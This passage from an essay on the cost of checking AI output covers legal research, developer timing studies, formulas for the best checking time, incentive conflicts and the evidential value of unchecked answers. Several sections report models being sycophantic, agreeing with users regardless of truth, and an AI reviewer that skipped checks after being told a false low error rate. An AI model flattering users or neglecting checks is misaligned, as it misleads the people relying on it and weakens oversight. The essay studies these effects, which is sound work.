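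### The verification-value paradox in legal work

Yuvaraj argues that in law, reviewing a model's output uses up most of the efficiency gain. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his definition of a model's net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of manually checking the outputs for accuracy, completeness and relevance. He argues that any increase in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify, so the net value is often negligible. In a commentary for the University of Auckland, he calls this a hypothesis, reasoning that lawyers must stand by everything they submit and that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more.

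Above the Law gives an example in which a model does legal research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per case. The break-even acceptance rate is 80%, and even a perfect model could make the work only 1.25 times as fast. Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. If whole research memos failed at those rates and had to be redone, the ten-hour job would take between 9.7 and 11.3 hours, so "negligible" would be a fair description of the time saved.

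The practitioner replying in Slaw says that firms use AI for particular parts of a file, and that a lawyer who edits a decent first draft works faster than one who writes every word. The practitioner also complains that Yuvaraj gives only one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court and offers no time-and-motion studies. A reader who disagreed with the practitioner commented that it can take a long time to establish that an invented case doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and case databases don't create. The reader added that lawyers must also look for what the model left out.

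Yuvaraj assumes that for research, drafting and document review, the time needed for review (R) is close to the time needed to do the work by hand (H). Slaw assumes that R is well below H for many tasks, and that much of R is work a careful lawyer would do anyway. A lawyer who finds cases by hand also reads them before citing them, so H already includes the reading. If ten hours of research consist of four hours finding cases and six reading them, a model that supplies a good list could save up to four hours. However, Slaw also says that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. For them, the reading would be extra work, though arguably they should have been doing it already.

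Yuvaraj and Slaw can both be right about different tasks. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. But neither Yuvaraj nor Slaw gives measured values of H and R for any legal task, so the size of the saving is still a guess.

Yuvaraj's stronger claim, that verification grows along with efficiency, doesn't follow from the formula, because a faster model lowers M without changing R. High stakes call for more checking, but that is also true of a junior's memo. Review could still grow if people used faster models to produce more work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than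 those gains. This supports Yuvaraj's worry, but we can't tell from growth rates alone whether review used up the gains, because a small amount of review can grow quickly and still be small.

### Programmers timed with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the total time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

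Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. People's impressions, including Evans's impression that his checking took as long as the work, are therefore poor evidence of time saved.

Review explains only part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code, but they spent only 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and doing nothing visible on screen. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, which is what the formula would predict, because familiarity lowers H and so raises the acceptance rate a model needs.

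The study was small, and its confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 2% to 39% longer. Lijo reproduced the result from the public data, but a method better suited to so few developers gave an interval that just included zero. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from large, mature projects with high standards, and say the results are compatible with big savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

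METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time per task hard to record. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but it considers its data only "very weak evidence" of how much. Neither study covers the models released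 later in 2026.

### The break-even cost of an escaped error

All these calculations count only the time until someone hands over the work. If a reviewer misses an error, somebody has to deal with it later. GDPval's formula treats every accepted draft as finished, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

To compare the time saved with the harm done, Lijo proposes dividing the average minutes saved per task by the increase in escaped errors per task. The result is the break-even time for fixing an escaped error, and the tool is worth using only if fixing one takes less time than that. For example, if a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three escaped errors per hundred tasks, the break-even time is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes (10 hours). The tool is then worth using if the user expects a typical error to take two hours to fix,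 but not if they expect it to take two weeks.

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants an ordinary-looking task, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right.

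The third group saved 11.5 minutes and had 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even time for correcting each extra wrong answer is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes. For the consultants with GPT-4 alone, it is 6.8/0.139, or about 49 minutes. Using the model saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took by hand. The harm from a wrong recommendation to a client would usually far outweigh the value of 48 minutes' work.

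These figures come from a task chosen because a 2023 model would do badly on it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not require the consultants to check everything the model wrote. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, the consultants who used it were about 25% faster and their work scored higher, so there is no trade-off between speed and quality and no break-even cost to calculate.

AI can also improve the work while making it slower. In a study of physicians by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo also cites, AI added about two minutes per case and raised the physicians' scores for clinical reasoning by 6.5%. The extra two minutes would be well worth it if they prevented a wrong diagnosis.

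## How much checking is worth its cost

In the calculations so far, a draft got either a fixed amount of review or none. In practice a reviewer can stop after two minutes or carry on for an hour. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst does better, but their brief still contains both wrong figures, and someone will have to deal with them later.

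### The best checking time

Lijo treats checking as a search and borrows a formula from Bernard Koopman's 1946 report on search for the US Navy. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. When κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds the error 63% of the time, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

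The error rate q is the share of drafts that contain an error. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes takes c minutes of someone's time later. R stood for review time in the break-even formula, but here it covers only the repair. Catching an error therefore saves c − R minutes.

After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × exp(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, so on average that minute saves

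q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

minutes of later trouble. The reviewer should carry on while this is more than one minute and stop when it falls to one. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error rate is below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, and the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table gives the best checking time at several error rates and shows what happens if errors become twice as quick to find.

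| Error rate before checking | Best checking time, κ = 5 | Errors that escape | Best checking time, κ = 2.5 | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 0.4 min | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 2.1 min | 0.42% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 7.9 min | 0.42% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 10.6 min | 0.42% |

The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so with κ = 5, a tenfold rise in the error rate adds about 11.5 minutes. Raising the stakes tenfold, to 6,000 minutes per escaped error, adds almost as much. At a 10% error rate, it takes the best checking time from 12 minutes to 24. Yuvaraj is right that higher stakes call for more verification, but on this formula the verification grows much more slowly than the stakes.

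### Faster work with just as many errors

In the table, the rate of undetected errors is the same whether the model is initially wrong 1% of the time or 30%. The reviewer stops when the chance of an undetected error has fallen to q†, because another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. Reaching that level takes longer with a worse model, but the level doesn't depend on the model. So while the model's error rate is above q†, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the error rate drops below q† and the reviewer no longer checks at all.

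At a 10% error rate, making checks quicker by halving κ cuts the checking time by about a third and halves the number of errors that escape. At a 1% error rate, it increases the checking time because more checks become worth making, but the average total, including later trouble from missed errors, still falls from 5.9 minutes to 4.7. This is a reason to prefer a tool whose answers are easier to check over a more accurate one when errors have serious consequences. Lijo presents these as predictions and has not tested the one about quicker checking.

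Ahuja measured how many answers a reviewer must check to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When a tool gave bare answers, the reviewer couldn't tell which to check first and had to check them all. When Ahuja required the tools to cite a passage and state a confidence for each answer, a reviewer who began with the least confident answers could stop after about 49% of them, even though the tools were no more accurate. Ahuja chose each stopping point on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool reread its own work reduced the share to check to 44%, but it took nearly twice as long and kept errors within the limit in only 16 of 20 set-ups. In summaries of real filings, stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the method would have helped least on the task most like the investor's.

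### Where the formula breaks down

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that reviewers raise no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that reviewers know the true error rate and decide in advance how long to check.

Letting the reviewer stop after finding an error makes little difference. Under that rule, 0.84% of drafts go out with an error when the error rate is 2%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more errors get through with a better model. The shape of the search curve matters more. When Lijo replaced the exponential curve with others, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed with the model.

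The exponential curve also never reaches 100%, which is wrong for a short list. The investor can check nine figures against their cited pages in 18 minutes, and after that no wrong figure should remain, however bad the model was. The formula is better suited to open-ended checking, such as testing the judgement about which company is soundest, because the checker can always look for one more reason to doubt it and has to stop at some point. Nobody has measured κ for that kind of work.

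For some readers κ is effectively infinite. Someone who has never heard of the birthday problem could study ChatGPT's calculation about the six-character codes all day without finding the flaw. Premise 1 of the dilemma divides outputs into those a user can verify and those they can't. In Lijo's terms, these are the two ends of a scale from a small κ to a very large one.

At the far end, the best checking time is zero, but the output may still be unsafe to use. With a 10% error rate and c = 600, an unchecked draft causes an average of 60 minutes of later trouble. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes, assuming the person makes no mistakes, so the unchecked draft still saves time. At a 20% error rate, the average rises to 120 minutes and writing by hand is better. Premise 2 therefore holds for unreliable models and mistakes that cause a lot of later trouble, but it is too strong as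 a general rule.

### The cost of trusting a model too much

Reviewers seldom know the true error rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model is m times as reliable as it is, so they believe the error rate is q/m. As long as they still do some checking, their mistake costs an average of

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, counting the later trouble.

If a model is wrong 10% of the time but its reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, then with κ = 5 the reviewer checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking but loses 46 minutes on average to the extra errors, a net loss of about 34 minutes. A reviewer who instead overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. Underrating a model is therefore safer than overrating it by the same factor. Skipping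 the check altogether requires good evidence, because showing that a model's error rate is below 0.85% would take about 350 audits that find no errors.

Over-trust could explain why Dell'Acqua's consultants worked faster and were wrong more often when they used GPT-4. Low stakes could also explain it, as Lijo acknowledges, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no real client.

### An AI reviewer that believed the wrong error rate

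Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief it reviewed gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from quarterly filings too recent to be in the model's training data. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from an earlier period or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

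When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2% it checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs, and from 10% upwards it checked every line of every brief. Its average effort rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the formula predicts, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than the partial check the formula calls for.

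Factory inspectors have long used a similar rule, usually credited to W. Edwards Deming, of inspecting either every part or none. The rule makes sense if every check is equally likely to find the fault. It didn't quite fit here, because the reviewer could pick out figures that looked suspicious. When Lijo limited the reviewer to a single lookup, it caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as checking a random line would have.

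In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in nine of the 40 (22.5%). By the time estimates in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only because it didn't look up those lines. Not looking was the right decision given the stated rate, which was below the break-even rate of 4.5%, so the fault lay in the stated rate.

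Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In another set of trials, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of briefs.

The study also includes a review that wasn't worth doing. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. The reviewer, told nothing about Haiku's record, checked every line of 20 of those briefs and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone.

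This is a small study by one author, who used Claude to help run the experiment and write the paper. It can support a causal claim, because the reviewer saw the same drafts under both stated error rates, and Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run. The effect was also large, with a 95% interval of 10 to 35 percentage points for the increase in escaped errors. But the study didn't test people, and it covers only one AI reviewer, one kind of task and planted errors. The reviewer also had explicit prices to work with, which few people do. The study is good evidence that being told a false error rate can stop an AI reviewer from checking, but the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

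Some evidence suggests that people respond less strongly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, sometimes with a prediction from GPT-4o. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the precision of their own judgement. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, which is close to how Ahuja's reviewers would divide their time.

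### When the worker's best choice harms the employer

Lijo's formula counts the whole cost of an escaped error, even if it falls on somebody else, but a worker might count only their own share. Suppose the cost is 600 minutes, but only 60 of them fall on the worker who let the error through. With c = 60, the worker's threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 10%, so checking a model that is wrong 10% of the time isn't worthwhile for them. The employer would want 12 minutes of checking on every draft from the same model.

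*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker weighs the chance of success against their own effort. The employer has more to gain or lose from the result and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

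In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, and each point of effort the worker spends also takes 0.3 points from the employer. Consider a task that takes 2 points of effort by hand. Delegating it to the AI without checking the output saves the worker those 2 points and loses 1.4 through the lower success rate, so the worker gains 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 points through the extra failures and saves 0.6, so the employer loses 2 overall. Workers who are good at spotting errors would gain more by checking. Those who would catch less than about a quarter of the AI's errors even at full effort have no reason to check, so they delegate blindly.

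A tiny difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker delegates to the AI at all. If a task takes 1 point of effort by hand, a worker who could catch 41% of the AI's errors at full effort does every task by hand, while one who could catch 42% delegates every task and checks the results at about three-quarters of full effort. At that effort, the second worker catches only about 35% of the errors and has a success rate of 74%, compared with 75% for the first, so the employer is slightly worse off with the better checker.

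The switch is abrupt because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task benefits the worker, so does delegating the rest. Huang and colleagues also tried adding a small cost that rises faster the more a worker delegates. Workers near the boundary then delegated only some of their tasks, but some still harmed the employer.

A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker who used to do the 1-point task by hand now gains by delegating it without checking, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. In Lijo's basic formula, however, a better model never leads to more uncaught errors, because the reviewer takes everyone's costs into account.

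All of this follows from the equations and the chosen numbers, and Huang and colleagues don't estimate how many real workers are in this position. They illustrate the method with one radiologist and 38 chest X-rays. The radiologist got every finding right on 17 X-rays when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, while the AI got every finding right on 14. The difference of two X-rays between the radiologist's scores could easily be due to chance.

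Paying workers more for successful results makes some of them check more carefully, but with others the employer pays extra and gets little in return. A small reward for the checking itself reduces the range of workers who harm the employer by delegating to AI. To offer that reward, the employer needs to see how much each worker checks, for instance from a log of the pages they opened.

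## What an unchecked output is worth as evidence

Premise 2 of the dilemma is that a user who can't verify an output should not rely on it. This treats reliance as all or nothing, but people often act on reports they only partly believe, such as a forecast of rain. The likelihood ratio measures how much such a report should change someone's beliefs.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 50% chance of being able to repay its debt due next year, and asks a model whether the company can repay it. The model outputs yes for 90% of companies that can repay and 30% of those that can't. Out of 100 such companies, 50 can repay and 50 can't, so the model outputs yes for 45 that can and 15 that can't. Of the 60 companies that get a yes, 45 can repay, so a yes should raise the investor's estimate to 75%. A no should lower it to 12.5%, because only 5 of the 40 companies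 that get a no can repay.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an output is if the claim is true as if it is false. For this model's yes, it is 90%/30%, or 3. Multiplying the odds before the answer by this ratio gives the odds after it, so even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the investor had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a yes would have raised the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

Now suppose the model outputs "yes" 90% of the time whether or not the company can repay. Then the ratio is 1 and the investor's belief stays at 50%. A model adds nothing to what its user already believes when this ratio is 1. Galois' *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, a blog post about trust in language models, opens with a broken clock that is right twice a day. The clock's reading also has a ratio of 1, because its hands point to three o'clock whether or not it is three.

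A model can have a low error rate even when its answers have a likelihood ratio of 1. If 90% of the companies on a list can repay, a model that classifies all of them as able to repay is wrong only 10% of the time, but its answers carry no information. To work out the ratio, the investor needs to know how often the model classifies companies that can't repay as able to.

An unchecked figure can be much stronger evidence than an unchecked "yes", because the model could have given many different wrong figures. Before reading the brief, the investor might give any particular debt figure one chance in a thousand of being right. If the model copies such figures correctly 95% of the time, the figure in the brief is about 95% likely to be right.

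### Answers that can't change the decision

Whether a 75% belief that the company will repay is enough to justify buying its bonds depends on what the investor stands to gain or lose. Suppose buying earns $1,000 if the company repays and loses $1,500 if it doesn't. Buying is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 60% (1,500/2,500), so at 50% the investor stays out. After a yes from the model, buying gains $375 on average (0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 1,500). The model's answer is yes 60% of the time, so its unchecked answer is worth 0.6 × $375, or $225.

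If the possible gain were still $1,000 but the possible loss were $4,000, buying would make sense only if the chance of a gain were above 80%. Neither of the model's possible answers could raise the investor's estimate that high, so the answer would be worth nothing to this decision, even though it would be just as accurate as before. The same is true for any possible loss above $3,000.

With the same figures, a perfect check would let an investor buy only when the company could repay, for an average gain of $500. When the possible loss is $1,500, the model's unchecked answer provides $225 of that, so the check would add $275. When the possible loss is $4,000, the unchecked answer is worth nothing by itself, and the check would add the full $500. Premise 2 is therefore right about the riskier purchase but wrong about the safer one, even though the model is the same.

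### Models that agree with the user

A model's likelihood ratio can also depend on how the user asks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. Some movement can be reasonable, since the user may have information the model lacks.

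Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the majority. He considers a follower who repeats a guru's opinion and is just as likely to do so when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls this follower a "non-discriminating reflector" and shows that the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. A completely sycophantic model is a non-discriminating reflector of its user, so its agreement adds no evidence that the user is right.

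Real models are somewhere in between. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines a sycophancy rate, λ, as the share of answers in which a model gives the user's view regardless of its own. The table applies λ to the model with a ratio of 3, when the investor says they think the company can repay.

| Sycophancy rate | Yes if the company can repay | Yes if it can't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a yes |
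|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

At a rate of 0.5, a yes no longer raises the investor's belief above the 60% needed to buy, so the value of the answer falls from $225 to zero. A no still lowers the belief to 12.5% at any rate below 1, because a sycophantic answer, as defined here, never disagrees with the user. The investor therefore learns more from disagreement than from agreement, and would do better not to mention their own view.

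*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much 106 models agree with their users on 20 everyday choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat or renting versus buying. Each model had to answer yes or no about both options, which cancelled out its own preference. Models said yes to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") 48% of the time on average. When the user first said they had settled on that option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

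That makes an average of 72%, which limits how informative a yes can be. At that average, a model must answer yes to the worse of two options at least 44% of the time, even if it always answers yes to the better one. A yes is therefore at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as likely for the better option as for the worse one. Parikh's choices had no right answer, so the true ratio could be anywhere below that.

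Newer models often resist leading questions, but only with some phrasings. In five of the six model families Parikh followed over time, older releases agreed at least as much as usual when the user added "right?", while newer ones agreed less. But nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. One recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less than usual with "right?" and 48 points more with "I've settled on it". Parikh points out that a model that consistently discounted leading questions would answer the same way however the user phrased things, and none of the 106 models did.

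Other measurements also vary with the wording. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) scored how far models gave way to users on everyday moral disputes. With a strongly committed user, Claude Opus scored almost zero when the user phrased the matter as a question and 0.5 when the user phrased it as an instruction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used exam questions that a model answered correctly even after the options were reordered, and counted how many of those answers changed when the user gave a wrong opinion. All three models it tested gave way more often when the opinion came up over several rounds of conversation.

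*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found no consistent evidence that models give way on facts and flatter users' work through the same mechanism. A model that keeps to a correct debt figure when an investor disputes it may therefore still overpraise the investor's plan.

Users who don't know that a chatbot is sycophantic can become more confident in a false belief even if they reason perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates their beliefs correctly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The chatbot chooses each reply to support whatever the user has just said, whether or not the reply is true, so the user's confidence can grow with every round. For example, a user who starts at 50% and treats three agreeable replies as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, will reach 96%. If the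 true ratio is 1, they should have stayed at 50%.

### Trust without checking each case

Estimating a model's likelihood ratio requires comparing its past outputs with the truth. People use such track records to rely on instruments and experts without checking every case. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

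The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to anyone who doesn't know all the parts of it that bear on whether its results are justified. Most computer simulations are opaque in this sense, because nobody could follow every step. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives true results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism.

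Past successes are only part of scientists' evidence that a simulation is reliable. They also test the program against the mathematics and against measurements, ask experts whether the results are plausible, and check whether differently built simulations agree. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy closely agreed on when it would peak, though one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would fall ill. Durán and Formanek add that scientists also need reasons to trust the tests. Similarly, an investor would need some reason to trust the answer key behind a model's published score.

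A further problem, which Goldman noticed, is that a layperson who can't judge an expert's current answer usually can't judge the earlier ones either. His solution is that some claims become easier to check with time. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see. Likewise, an investor with no training in credit analysis could check a model's old judgements about which companies were soundest against which ones later defaulted. This takes years, though, and by then the investor will probably be using a different model.

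### Objections to trusting language models this way

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the reasons for trusting instruments and experts don't carry over to deep learning, the technology behind LLMs. People trust a thermometer partly because they understand the physics behind it, but they have no comparable understanding of how a neural network reaches its answers. They also can't presume, as they do with a colleague, that it has followed good professional practice. Duede doesn't think a good test score can replace these reasons, because networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use, and rare cases may still come up often enough to matter. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these systems, but thinks they need a new kind of justification.

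Computational reliabilists partly agree. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and says reliability is more than a track record. His example is a network that two researchers trained on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people. It was right about 95% of the time, but Durán argues that this gave them no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. The base rate is also a problem. If 1% of a population were criminals, and the network were right about 95% of them and 95% of everyone else (a likelihood ratio of 19), only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

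Another objection is that a language model has no reasons for what it says. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that LLMs at best reliably pass on information that people have already reasoned out, without access to the reasons. This alone doesn't make an output worthless, since a thermometer has no reasons either and its readings are still useful. The lack of reasons matters more when the model has no existing answer to pass on. The debt figure is in the filing, but perhaps nobody has compared these three companies.

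*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the concern that users will treat plausible language as a substitute for justification. Goldman worried about something similar with human experts, since a well-coached witness can answer quickly and smoothly without knowing more. If a model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that an answer is right.

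Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also argues that the internal features of a tool are indispensable to its reliability. This is a serious objection to reliabilism as a complete theory of justification. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a user can sometimes reasonably act on an unchecked output, which premise 2 denies. If outputs of the same kind have a good record, the user has a reason to act even without knowing why the record is good. But when something changes, a user who doesn't know why the record is good can't tell whether it still applies.

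### What a track record costs

One success is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that handles 99% of cases correctly is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass a one-case demonstration as a tool that handles 80% correctly. Ahuja tested AI tools on document work from regulated finance and compared this kind of demonstration with a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across repeated runs, identical answers to identical inputs, citations that appear in the document, and stated confidence that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Of 72 combinations of task, model and tool, 57 passed the demonstration and only 32 met the stricter standard.

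If a model's true error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, the user needs about 3/q audits with no errors, which is enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, the user needs 352 audits with no errors. If one of the audits finds an error, the total rises to about 560.

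At 18 minutes per brief, 352 audits of the investor's nine figures would take about 106 hours. An investor who reads one brief a week would need almost seven years. A bank that produces hundreds of briefs a month could finish in weeks, and it would lose little by doing so if it had planned to check those briefs anyway. (Auditing a sample can also help to correct totals, which is a separate use.)

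An error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses Humphreys's objection that a single egregious error can destroy trust in a system without noticeably changing its error rate. One example is a face-recognition system that has always picked out the right suspects and then identifies an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, so the solution is to improve the indicators.

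Lijo's formula deals with part of the objection by counting the time lost to errors. If an escaped error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.083%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,600 audits that find no errors. Skipping a check therefore requires the most evidence when mistakes do the most harm, which supports premise 2 better than the bare fact that nobody has checked.

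### When the record no longer applies

Lijo says that the 352 clean audits count only for "this kind of task". The maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why. Its guidance software reused code that had always worked on the Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the code to store, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán observes that the software had been reliable by a simple count of past successes.

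With a language model, a change of task can be harder to notice. In Ahuja's tests, the model that was 93% accurate overall was right only about half the time when asked whether a closing balance agreed with a list of transactions. Its answer to that question therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and someone who had seen only the overall score would have given it far too much weight.

A record also applies only to a particular model. Duede points out that networks with the same test score can behave differently in use, so a new version needs its own record, and the 352 audits have to be repeated. Galois adds that even an unchanged model can answer correctly once and be wildly wrong the next time, because it generates text partly at random. A record shows how often answers of a certain kind are right, but not which ones are wrong.

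A change of incentives can do the same damage. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, but a reader who judged company reports by the record of nonprofit ones would probably have trusted them too much. The equivalent for a model would be if its developer started training it to please users or to pass a particular test. Parikh warns that if developers trained models on questions ending in "right?", the models would pass a sycophancy test built on such questions but still give way to a hesitant user.

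### Stability when there is no ground truth

Some recommendations have no ground truth, so nobody can build a record of past successes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how consistent a recommendation stays when the question changes. They repeatedly ask a model to choose between two options, then swap the order or reword the question without changing its meaning. If the choice changes, the recommendation has no support. If it stays the same, they make the situation more specific and then move to broader or related situations, to see how far the recommendation extends.

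The investor could test the closing judgement by asking again with the company names in a different order. If the model picks a different company, the judgement is worthless. If the pick changes only when the investor mentions needing the money back within a year, the judgement may still hold for someone who can wait.

Vardi and Sedoc found that recommendations that passed more of the tests tended to be ones that people independently agreed on. This was true of all seven models, though for one the link could have been due to chance. The tests also captured information that the models' stated confidence did not. But people can agree on something false, and a wrong answer can be stable enough to pass every test, so the tests are more useful for identifying bad recommendations than for confirming good ones.

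### Triage by stated confidence

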